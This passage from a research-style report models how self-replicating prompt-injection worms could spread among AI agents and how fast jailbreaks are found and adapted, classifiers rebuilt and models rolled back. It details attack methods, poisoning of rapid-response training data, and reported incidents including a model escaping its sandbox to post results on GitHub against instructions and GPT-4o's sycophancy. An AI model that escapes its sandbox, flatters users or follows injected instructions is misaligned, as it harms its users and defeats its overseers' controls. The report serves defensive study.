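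Cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters then estimated how much difference this would make, assuming that anyone could download the AI model and run it without safeguards. Their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

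Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and Halstead and Righetti describe the results as order-of-magnitude guides. The timing forecasts are also out of date, because the survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. The median expert had expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. The damage estimates are less affected, because they already assumed that AI had reached that level.

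The survey also included a question about giving trusted defenders a model four months before its general release. The median respondents thought this would reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months would be enough. Slammer supports their doubts, since at least 75,000 machines were still vulnerable six months after Microsoft released its patch. Early access can help defenders find flaws and write patches, but most of the benefit is lost if customers don't install them.

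### What carries over to AI agents

Agents that use a hosted model can be patched faster than the sixteen days it took for Code Red. The company that runs the model can add a filter or replace the model for all its customers at once, without waiting for them to install anything. This is similar to the position of the large Internet providers in *Internet Quarantine*, a few of which could block most of the worm's paths. The company can't do this for agents running on their owners' hardware, so the compromise could keep spreading among them.

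Central updating helps only once a fix exists. The four worms exploited flaws that already had fixes, so almost all of the delay came from installing them. An attacker who finds a new self-replicating prompt can use it without disclosing it, so defenders may not start work on a fix until the outbreak has begun. For a hosted model, most of the delay is therefore likely to come from noticing the attack and building the fix.

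A machine infected with Slammer could send the worm to others as fast as its connection allowed, whereas an agent has to read a message and produce text before it can pass anything on. The fastest published rate for the email worm Morris II implies that infections double every 50 minutes to 5.5 hours, which is slower than Code Red. A compromise could spread much faster between agents that talk to each other continuously, because a model can answer in seconds.

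Filters may also have less time than the worm figures suggest. The two-hour limit in *Internet Quarantine* assumes that every copy of the worm looks alike. Moore and colleagues point out that if every copy looked different, a filter would need a new signature for each infected machine and would perform no better than a blacklist, so its time limit would fall to 20 minutes. Agents that reword an injected instruction as they pass it on could create the same problem, unless the filter recognises what the instruction is meant to do. These instructions also arrive in the same emails and files as ordinary work, rather than through a little-used port, so a filter broad enough to catch every version would probably block some legitimate messages too.

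Code Red and Slammer were easier to remove than an infection that spreads between AI agents. Restarting a machine cleared either worm, and the patch then prevented reinfection. An attacker's instruction saved in an agent's memory can survive both the restart and the patch.

Microsoft's patch also closed the flaw that Slammer needed, so the worm could not infect a patched server. Prompt injection has no single flaw to close, so a fix for agents usually makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out. The share of attacks it must block depends on R0. At the values of 21 to 32 projected for AgentWorm, even a fix that reached every agent at once would have to block 95–97% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed for the outbreak to shrink.

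## Estimating how fast attackers find and alter jailbreaks

A fix for prompt injection usually blocks only some attempts, so an attacker can respond by changing the message. Whether patching works therefore depends partly on how fast the attacker can find and alter attacks. Discovery time runs from the start of a search to the first working attack. Alteration time runs from when a patch blocks that attack to when the attacker has a version that gets past the patch.

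The time attackers take to find a jailbreak affects how often outbreaks start, but it doesn't give defenders more time during an outbreak, because the search ends before the attack compromises its first agent. Attackers alter the jailbreak while defenders are responding, so a patch that takes a day to build may be useless if the attacker needs only an hour to get around it.

Altering an attack probably takes less time than finding one, since the attacker can reuse what the first search revealed. Software exploits offer a rough comparison. In an OpenAI lab test, the company's GPT-6 Astra model took 29 hours to build a working exploit for a browser version that lacked some of the public release's protections, then 12 more hours to adapt it to the public release. That was a single run, and jailbreaks may behave differently.

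An attacker can also prepare alterations in advance. Someone who finds five quite different attacks and releases only one has four replacements ready when the patch arrives, so the alteration time is close to zero. Defenders can't tell from the first attack whether the attacker has others ready.

### Queries, money and expert hours

Researchers measure these searches in queries (test messages sent to the target), computing time, money or hours of expert work. Many of the published figures come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose red team attacks AI companies' safeguards so the companies can fix them. The table uses AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its post *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an article in The Decoder and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Every row describes a universal jailbreak, which works on many different harmful requests.

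| Target | Effort needed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model, biological misuse | 10 minutes of expert time | The weakness was already public |
| Another leading model, released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours of expert time | Testers had to develop a new attack |
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 queries, about $330 | Months of preparation |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | 800,000 queries, about $210 | Months of preparation; no account bans |
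| GPT-5.5, hacking requests | 6 hours | The attack worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied |
| GPT-5.6, hacking requests, over several rounds of fixes | Often a matter of hours | Testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning |

Only the last row gives much evidence of how fast attackers alter jailbreaks. AISI reported jailbreaks to OpenAI, OpenAI improved its safeguards, and AISI attacked again, finding universal jailbreaks in every round. However, AISI's testers knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and saw immediately which messages the classifiers flagged, so an outsider would probably need longer. The closest figure for an attack that spreads between agents comes from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which needed 4,002 trial runs against GPT-5.6 Luna, but this measures discovery rather than alteration.

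The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on what the attacker wants. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies have concentrated their defences on a few dangers like biological misuse. An instruction to forward an email or edit a shared file does not resemble a request for help with a pathogen, so the shorter times may be the better guide for agents.

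The dollar figures leave out most of the work. AISI spent months developing its method, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. But an attacker has to do this work only once. After a patch, the attacker can run the same program again and pay only for the queries, so a method that is slow to develop can still produce altered jailbreaks quickly.

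The search time depends on how fast the attacker can send queries. Sending 660,000 queries takes about 18 hours at ten a second and 15 months at one a minute. Limiting the query rate could therefore delay this kind of search far more than merely making it more expensive, provided the attacker can't spread the work over many accounts.

### Attacks that adapt to a defence

In most automated attacks, a program proposes some messages, tests them on the target, scores the results and revises the most promising messages for the next batch. It learns more from each test if it has the model's weights, because it can use them to estimate which changes should help. If it sees only the replies, it has to judge from their text, and a classifier may reveal only whether it blocked the message.

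An influential 2023 method used the target model's weights and ran 500 rounds of 512 queries, 256,000 in all, to tune a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). In another 2023 method, one language model wrote prompts to jailbreak another, and the paper's title claimed jailbreaks in twenty queries. Such methods could break undefended models, but skilled people routinely did better.

Many developers went on to test their defences against fixed lists of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Two defences that made the user's instructions more prominent let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a standard list, but over 95%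 of the adapted ones. Against a model trained to resist injections, adapting the attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%.

A difference that large would reverse a forecast of whether an outbreak grows. If a compromised agent contacts ten others, a 1% success rate gives an R of 0.1 and the outbreak dies out almost at once, while a 95% success rate gives an R of 9.5 and the outbreak grows.

The low figures were misleading because developers had often built their defences around the kinds of attack on the list. An attacker who sees a message fail will try something else, which a test with a fixed list leaves out. Keeping the defence secret helped only a little. One of the 12 defences relied on a hidden check, and the search program beat it 76% of the time with no information that the check existed, and 95% of the time when the researchers gave it full details of the defence.

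Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, so they allowed themselves plenty of computing power. Their results show that attackers can adapt, but not how long it takes. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time.

### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-Red, the automated attacker that later found the self-replicating injections. A program chooses a task and one place where an outsider's text could appear, such as the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal. GPT-Red tests draft attacks on a defender model and submits its best one. If the attack stays within the rules, the program inserts it, lets the defender continue its task, and uses the outcome to train both models.

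In an experiment with smaller models, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist one strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Wallace and colleagues also found that an attacker trained against a single defender tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, while training against several defenders made it look for each one's weaknesses. Many attacks from an early version of the attacker failed on other models, so an attacker who switches targets may have to search again.

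*GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the system of the same name, reports a test on a copy of a public prompt injection contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios when attacking GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

Some of that lead came from being able to test drafts. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote one attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of kinds of attack that it never produces.

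OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user types the attack into the chat. Attacks that spread between agents are indirect, meaning they arrive in an email, file or web page. GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time in a version of the contest that OpenAI had kept out of training.

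These are rates per attempt, so they can't be compared with the 84%, which is a share of scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker would need about 1,400 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 4%, the attacker would need 17. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may fail repeatedly in a few weak spots and never elsewhere, but a low average rate doesn't mean that an attack is hard to find.

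A more serious limitation is that OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, whose attacks it had trained on, while GPT-Red had trained only against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. If GPT-Red also trained against GPT-5.6, its success rate would probably rise again, as it did in the smaller experiment. OpenAI also held back some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some whole types of task from training. On these, GPT-5.6's resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Those tests were deliberately hard and sometimes graded wrongly, so they understate how well GPT-5.6 would do in ordinary use.

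Resisting a new attacker is better evidence, because the model can't have learned that attacker's habits. The results against new attackers are worse. AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, and the tuned attack in the *Share-Borne* experiments spread among Luna agents. Both tests had different goals from GPT-Red's, but they suggest that GPT-Red had missed many weaknesses.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes rerunning old jailbreaks to check that the fixes still hold, and running new attacks with its latest automated attackers. On OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reduces failures by a factor of almost five. The score alone doesn't show how Astra would do against an attacker who adapts to it.

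### Who can search faster

One argument that attackers have the advantage is that they can stop after one success, while defenders have to keep looking after they find a weakness. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 80 years. AISI still found more, often within hours.

Attackers may also be able to test attacks without the defender noticing. In one experiment, OpenAI gave GPT-Red a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red refined its attack in the simulation, then used it on the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. Anyone monitoring only the real agent would have missed the earlier attempts. A real attacker would first need a good enough copy of the target, which is easiest to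 build when the agent runs on widely available software.

Defenders have advantages too. They can search for jailbreaks before release and give their testers information that an attacker lacks. In earlier work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI access to unreleased safeguards and its monitors' reasoning, and switched off some protections so that testers could examine the others separately. An outsider has to get past all the protections at once and may not know which one blocked a message.

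Defenders can use what they learn this way to stop a particular attack completely. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after further changes to the safeguards. But that result covers only the attack OpenAI already had, and OpenAI reports that AISI expects more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

For a hosted model, the defender's best advantage may be control over accounts. AISI developed and ran its attack on GPT-5's classifier using accounts that were exempt from bans. If the 800,000 queries had come from ordinary accounts, and OpenAI had flagged half of them and banned each account after 50 flags, the attacker would have needed 8,000 accounts. AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many messages instead of judging each one alone. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra so that it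 can be made more cautious with users it considers high-risk.

This works less well against people than against automated search. An expert who needs six hours may send too few messages to stand out, and one who pays for an ordinary business account may look like any other customer.

An attacker can download an open-weight model and test jailbreaks on private hardware, where the developer can't limit queries, ban accounts or watch for patterns. The attacker can also calculate directly how the model responds to small changes in the prompt, but Nasr and colleagues found that approach still unreliable and preferred methods that work on the text. The attacker probably gains more from being able to run unlimited tests that nobody else sees.

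AISI points out that attackers can easily remove an open-weight model's refusals and that its developer can't patch the copies other people hold. But in an attack that spreads between agents, the attacker can't change the weights that other people's agents run on. Their operators can still patch them by adding a filter or installing a better model, though this depends on every operator doing it. The developer's search for jailbreaks before release also retains some value, because the resistance the developer trains into the weights stays there unless an operator removes it.

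### When the message changes as it spreads

An attack can also change without its author's help, because agents often reword what they pass on. Copies that get past a filter reach more agents, so over time the outbreak could shift towards versions the filter misses.

Most changes probably won't help the attack, and in the *ClawWorm* experiments they often stopped it from spreading. AISI found that random variations failed completely even against basic classifiers. But agents tend to restate an instruction as ordinary office prose rather than reword it at random, and Nasr and colleagues found that many of the messages that beat their detectors looked harmless.

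To keep the outbreak going, a variant has to get past the filter and still spread well enough to keep R above one. It can lose up to 1 − 1/R0 of its original success rate, which is also the share of agents that a perfect patch has to cover. That limit is 75% if R0 was 4 but only 23% if it was 1.3, so an attack that spreads easily can lose much more of its success rate to rewording than one that barely spreads.

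An escaping variant is one that meets both requirements. Defenders fall behind if escaping variants appear faster than they can patch them. Let C be the number of compromised agents, k the number of messages each sends to other agents per hour, u the chance that a message is a new escaping variant, and D the hours needed to patch one. New variants then appear C·k·u times an hour, and defenders fall behind when:

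C·k·u·D > 1

Suppose each compromised agent sends ten messages an hour, one message in a million is an escaping variant, and a patch takes 24 hours. Variants appear faster than patches once more than about 4,200 agents are compromised. With 400 compromised agents, a new variant would appear only about every ten days. One in a million is an invented value for u, which is hard to measure because it depends on the filter as well as the attack. But the formula gives defenders another reason to act early, since a small outbreak produces fewer variants.

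Some of those variants may exist before the first filter does. If the number of compromised agents doubles every four hours, the agents will have sent about 580,000 messages by the time there are 10,000 of them. With the same u, there is a 44% chance that at least one of those messages would get past the filter.

Defenders fall behind gradually, not suddenly at the threshold. If a patch takes 24 hours and variants appear at random every three days on average, at least one unpatched variant will be in circulation 28% of the time. If variants appear every 12 hours on average, that rises to 86%, and a team that can work on only one patch at a time will face an ever-longer queue. Even a single variant can do a lot of harm while waiting for a patch. If the number of agents it has compromised doubles every four hours, that number grows 64-fold in a day.

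A person deliberately altering the attack could be much faster than random changes, particularly in a small outbreak. AISI's times for finding jailbreaks are in hours, whereas one repair with known dates may have taken up to 19 days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted it three days later because of a jailbreak that helped with hacking. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the model returned on 1 July with the problem addressed. Those 19 days include the government's decision to lift the restriction, so the fix itself may have taken much less time.

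A new version normally has to start spreading from a few agents, which gives defenders some time. But if compromised agents fetch their instructions from a page the attacker controls, the attacker can update all of them at once.

Defenders can also keep up without patching faster if each patch blocks more than the attack that prompted it. If a filter blocks 90% of the variants that would otherwise have got through, new working variants appear a tenth as often, and defenders can take ten times as long over each patch without falling behind. Researchers test rapid-response filters to estimate how many variants a patch built from a few examples will block.

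## Building a fix from a few observed attacks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only one or a few examples. The defender detects an attack that worked, groups it with similar cases, and has a language model write many variants of it. The defender then trains or adjusts a defence on those variants, checks that harmless traffic still gets through, and releases the result.

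### The original experiment

Peng and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots, using six jailbreaking strategies against three models: GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. For each model, a separate model called an input classifier read every request and blocked those that looked harmful. For each strategy, another language model tried 1,000 times to write a variant that used the same trick to ask for something else. The researchers then compared five ways of using these variants.

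| Defence | How it works | Performance on altered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Trains the input classifier further on the variants and on harmless requests | Best of the five |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks | Much weaker than on the original strategies |
| Embedding classifier | Turns each request into numbers that represent its meaning, which a simple statistical model then sorts | Much weaker than on the original strategies |
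| Examples in the prompt | Shows the input classifier the five most similar known attacks beside each new request | Only somewhat weaker |
| Added reminder | Appends a short text to each request to neutralise the attack | Sometimes better than on the original strategies |

The classifier fine-tuned with one example of each strategy cut attack success by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered ones. The altered attacks represented an attacker who adapts, for instance by disguising the text differently. But the researchers chose the alterations in advance and did not search for ones that would beat the updated classifier. Nasr and colleagues did run that kind of search against other defences.

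Most of the benefit came from the variants. When the researchers trained the classifier on the single example repeated many times, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average. With the same amount of training data but variants from 1,000 attempts, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. A classifier trained on one repeated attack can learn to recognise its subject or a particular phrase. The variants change the subject but keep the trick, so a classifier trained on them probably learns to recognise the trick.

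Using a stronger generator helped much less than generating more variants. Replacing the weakest model tested with the strongest cut attack success by only about 40%, and the improvement was uneven. Rewriting an example around a new request is fairly easy, so a small model may already do it well enough. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the baseline for variants was having none, while the baseline for generators was a weaker model that already worked. Still, a team in a hurry should generate more variants with whatever model it has rather than wait for a better one.

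The experiment's assumptions suit chatbots better than an outbreak. Peng and colleagues assumed the defender could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards from the model's answer, and they did not measure how long the defender would take to respond. They warned that attackers who know the defence might exploit it, and that the method works best when each failure does little harm, which leaves time to patch. But a self-replicating prompt may start an outbreak with one success, even if that success does almost no harm itself.

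### Detecting an attack and grouping similar cases

To detect an attack, a defender needs records of what agents read and did, and a way to identify successful attacks in those records. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes several ways the company learns of jailbreaks that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Slower classifiers examine conversations afterwards and can be more accurate than live ones because no user is waiting. Anthropic also pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak and hires firms to watch forums and black markets.

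A bounty helps only if a friendly researcher finds the attack first, and a self-replicating prompt can spread without ever appearing on a forum. Agent operators would also have to check for actions that no user requested, such as an unexpected instruction in an outgoing email. If they miss these, they may first learn of the attack from a complaint by a user or another company.

The team must then decide how urgent the attack is. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Raters score how much new ability the attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds no new ability rates 0 without further scoring, although raters can raise the result at their discretion.

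None of the four scores measures whether one successful attack leads to more. A prompt that only adds advertisements to emails could rate 0 while the number of compromised agents doubles every few hours. For agents, the scale would also need an estimate of R or the doubling time.

A defender can group attack reports to learn whether ten of them describe one attack or ten different ones. Peng and colleagues assumed that a defender couldn't tell the strategies apart, so they skipped this step and generated each variant from a single example.

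Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a defence that groups requests with similar meanings. Once a group has five requests, a language model reads a sample and decides whether to block the whole group. This cut the success rates of two automated jailbreak searches from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%.

When Sabolić and colleagues adapted the searches to the defence, the attack success rate rose to between 97% and 100%. They also showed how an attacker could make the defence block groups of harmless requests. In the main test, one of the adapted attacks had access to the defender's grouping settings, a worst case for the defender.

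Copies of a self-replicating prompt might be easier to group, because the attacker doesn't write each one. But each copy sits inside an ordinary email or file, and a program that compares whole messages may group them by the topic of the surrounding text. An operator could instead group the messages by what the agents did after reading them. If one attack is split across many small groups, the same unwanted action will appear in all of them.

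### Generating variants and training the defence

The defender needs a generator that will write attacks. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini, which has adjustable safety filters, because GPT and Claude models refused to write attacks. Operators should therefore choose a generator before they need one, as they should with models for analysing attack logs.

Even a generator that doesn't refuse produces some faulty variants. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, some variants no longer contained a harmful request. If too many variants are faulty or too similar, the classifier can do well on them but badly on the next real attack, so the best test uses real attacks that arrived later.

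Anthropic ran such a test on about 16,000 prompts that people had written to try to break an early classifier. It trained a new classifier on variants of the earlier half, and attack success on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is better evidence than the altered attacks in the original experiment, because the later prompts came from people who were trying to get past a classifier. However, they were attacking the early classifier, so they had no chance to adapt to the new one.

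Attackers can also corrupt the training data through the jailbreaks that a rapid-response system collects as examples. By contaminating 1% of the training data, Huang and colleagues made the classifier block up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request, or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks with a chosen feature.

A defender in an outbreak could be more exposed than that, since the attacker may have written the messages that nearly all the training examples are based on. Checking that each variant is an attack before training on it should catch some of the contamination.

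The leading laboratories now rely heavily on classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, which works in two stages. A detector that uses very little compute monitors the main model's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has also used classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity.

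Automated search is much harder to stop. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), AISI's automated attack got 92–100% of test queries past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, and the jailbroken models lost less than 5% of their ability. The only feedback the attack needs is whether each message was blocked (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, 2026).

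A classifier built from examples may do better during an outbreak than those percentages suggest, because most of the attacks it screens will be copies of one attack. It will do worse if the attacker searches for a new attack that gets past the updated classifier and releases it.

### Checking that harmless traffic still gets through

A filter that blocked every email would stop an email worm, but it would also block legitimate email. The first version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real conversations and added 23.7% to computing costs. Cunningham and colleagues ran the newer system on live traffic for a month without affecting users, and it flagged 0.05% of requests.

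Agents make many more requests per task than people do, so even a low rate of false alarms can affect many tasks. If each step of a 200-step task had an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, about 10% of tasks would have at least one. At 0.38%, more than half would. OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity.

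An average can also hide a serious problem in one subject. When Anthropic trained its rapid-response classifier, false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Peng and colleagues kept refusals of ordinary chat requests low, but acknowledge that training on the same kind of chat probably helped. Defenders therefore need to test each important type of work separately, which would also help them notice contaminated training data.

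Such a check takes longer for a defender with less traffic. A team needs 50,000 harmless messages to see about 25 false alarms at a rate of one in 2,000. A provider that handles a million messages an hour collects those in three minutes, but a company whose agents handle 2,000 a day needs 25 days. A small operator should save a large set of ordinary messages in advance and run each new filter on it.

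Tightening a classifier in a hurry can increase false alarms, as it did for Claude Fable 5. After Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in more than 99% of cases. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms as Anthropic adjusted its classifiers to new threats.

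Reducing false alarms can take much longer than creating them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut these diversions by about 85% in August, two months after the launch. The company had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and preparing new training data.

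In a fast outbreak, it makes sense to release a broad filter first and narrow it later, because the number of compromised agents may double every few hours, while the harm from false alarms grows steadily as the filter runs. The operator can reduce that harm by holding suspicious messages for later delivery instead of deleting them. Diverting them to another model, as Anthropic did, would help only if that model resists the attack.

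### How long it takes to release a fix

Building the classifier can be the quickest part of deploying a fix. Anthropic built one in 30–40 minutes and evaluated it in another one to two hours, but reports that putting it into production could take days. If an outbreak doubles every four hours, it grows at most 1.6-fold during the building and evaluation. If release then takes three days, the outbreak can double 18 more times, enough to turn one compromised agent into about 260,000.

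Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available for at most one day in every five to ten. That may be acceptable for the danger the company had in mind, someone who needs weeks of help to develop a weapon. But a single day would be far too long for a self-replicating prompt like Morris II, which multiplies 21-fold in a day at its fastest published rate.

OpenAI has tried to find attacks before outsiders do. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this work on Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. OpenAI trained a model to attack that agent. Like GPT-Red, which came later, this model tests draft attacks before submitting one. It can also see the full reasoning and actions of the simulated agent it tests them on.

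In one test, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

When the attacking model finds a new class of successful injections, OpenAI trains the agent's model to ignore them. It also uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring and the agent's standing instructions. By December 2025, one round of this process had produced a retrained model that OpenAI released to all Atlas users.

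A defender who releases a fix before anyone uses the attack has no response delay. But OpenAI did not publish how long it took to get from discovery to release, which would matter if an attacker found the injection first. The company also plans to use the same process against attacks it observes from outsiders, and in those cases the compromise could spread while the model is being retrained.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation combined ordinary software flaws with an agent hijacking attack on ChatGPT Agent, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. But closing a software flaw can stop a combined attack like this without making the model more resistant to hijacking, so the quick fix doesn't show that OpenAI could retrain a model in a day.

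| Response | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier from generated variants, Anthropic | 1.5 to 2.7 hours | Building and evaluation, not release |
| Adjusting existing classifiers, Anthropic's plan | Often 1–10 days | Response to a vulnerability |
| Developing a new kind of defence, Anthropic's plan | Weeks to months | Response to a more fundamental weakness |
| ChatGPT Agent attack, OpenAI | Within one business day | Report to fix |
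| Fable 5 bypass, Anthropic | 19 days | Suspension to restored access, including the government's decision |
| Atlas update, OpenAI | Not published | Discovery to release |

All these times start after someone has noticed the problem. They also come from companies that control their own hosted models, so other operators may take longer to patch every deployed copy.

### What a cut in attack success does to R

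Suppose a fix cuts the chance that each contact compromises an agent by 93.6%, and nothing else changes. R then falls to 6.4% of its earlier value, so the outbreak dies out only if R was below about 15.6. An R of 20, for example, would fall to 1.28, and the outbreak would continue. The R0 projected for AgentWorm is above 15.6, so this fix alone would not stop an attack that spreads at that rate.

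The fix would still slow the attack. In the simple epidemic model, the early growth rate is proportional to R − 1, so cutting R from 20 to 1.28 slows growth by a factor of about 68. An outbreak that had doubled every four hours would then double about every 11 days, which could give defenders time to build a better fix and clean the compromised agents.

These figures assume that every agent has the fix. If R0 is 10, a perfect fix has to reach just over 90% of agents, but one that blocks 93.6% of otherwise successful attempts has to reach just over 96%.

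However, Peng and colleagues counted an attack as successful when a chatbot gave a harmful answer, so their success rate is not a transmission probability. To spread, an attack also has to reach an agent's context, take over its task and get into something that another agent reads. Ma and colleagues' equation for spread between agents, like the one for Agent Smith, requires rates of transmission and recovery, and a chatbot benchmark measures neither.

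A filter could therefore reduce R by more than 93.6% if it also checked outgoing messages, or by less if it missed instructions buried in long emails.

The average can also hide differences between versions of an attack. A 93.6% cut might mean that every copy has a small chance of getting through, or that 6.4% of versions get through as easily as before. In the second case, if R was 10 before the fix, it would still be 10 for those versions, and they would soon make up most of the outbreak. Defenders should record which versions succeed as well as how many.

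A better test would release the attack into a sealed group of agents that exchange realistic emails and files, with and without the fix, and count how many others each compromised agent compromises. It would need a fair number of trials. If each compromised agent contacts ten others, the transmission probability must be below 10% to keep R below one. Even if the attack failed in 30 out of 30 independent contacts, the true probability could be as high as 9.5%, so 30 failures would be barely enough.

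## Deploying the fix: updates, rollbacks, model replacement and memory cleaning

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts and impulses. The dates of the rollback show how fast a large provider can change a model for everyone, although this fault wasn't a compromise and couldn't spread between chats.

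OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the release and rollback of a ChatGPT update. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the fault was clear, and late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Free users got the old version first and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

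A fast outbreak can grow a lot in a day. If the number of compromised agents doubles every four hours and a rollback takes 12 hours to reach half of all agents, the ratio in the rollout formula is 3. The outbreak would then grow 2.5-fold if the rollback also cured compromised agents, and up to 20-fold if it only protected clean ones. A rollback normally only protects clean agents, because it changes the model but not the memory.

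| Route | Time to start | Time to reach everyone | Main side effect | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side filter | 1.5–2.7 hours to build and evaluate at Anthropic, then possibly days to release | Short for a hosted model, since one change covers all traffic | Blocks some harmless messages | Memory; agents that don't use the server |
| Changed instructions | The day the fault became clear, for GPT-4o | Not published | Can alter behaviour on unrelated tasks | Memory; the model's weakness |
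| Rollback | The next day, for GPT-4o | About 24 hours | Loses improvements and may bring back old flaws | Memory; flaws that both versions share |
| Rotation | Quick only if the operator has already tested a replacement | Depends on each operator | Tasks tuned to the old model may fail | Memory |
| Retraining | Probably weeks | As long as any model release | New behaviour that needs testing | Memory; copies that nobody updates |
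| Reset | Moments for one agent | No published figure for a large fleet | Lost work; repeated actions | Susceptibility; shared files; actions already taken |

OpenAI had a harder repair to make in 2026, when it withdrew internal access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one of the failures. Staff had told the model to post some results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and published the results on GitHub.

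OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures and retrained it. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can stop it, then restored limited access. It has not published how long the pause lasted. OpenAI could switch the model off during this work because only a limited group of its own staff were using it. A provider whose customers depend on a model would find that much harder.

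Switching off the model did not stop what it had written from spreading. OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly, but other people working on the same public challenge had already read it, and six later record submissions cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which was being tested by another company. The idea was a harmless way to train a small model faster. An unsafe strategy could spread the same way, and neither a rollback nor retraining at OpenAI would have affected the agents that read it.

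### Why a new model can inherit the compromise

An agent that switches models keeps its messages, files, memories and configuration, so the new model will read whatever an attack left there. The attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* persisted in private memory and shared files, and the one in *ClawWorm* was in a configuration file that loads at the start of every session.

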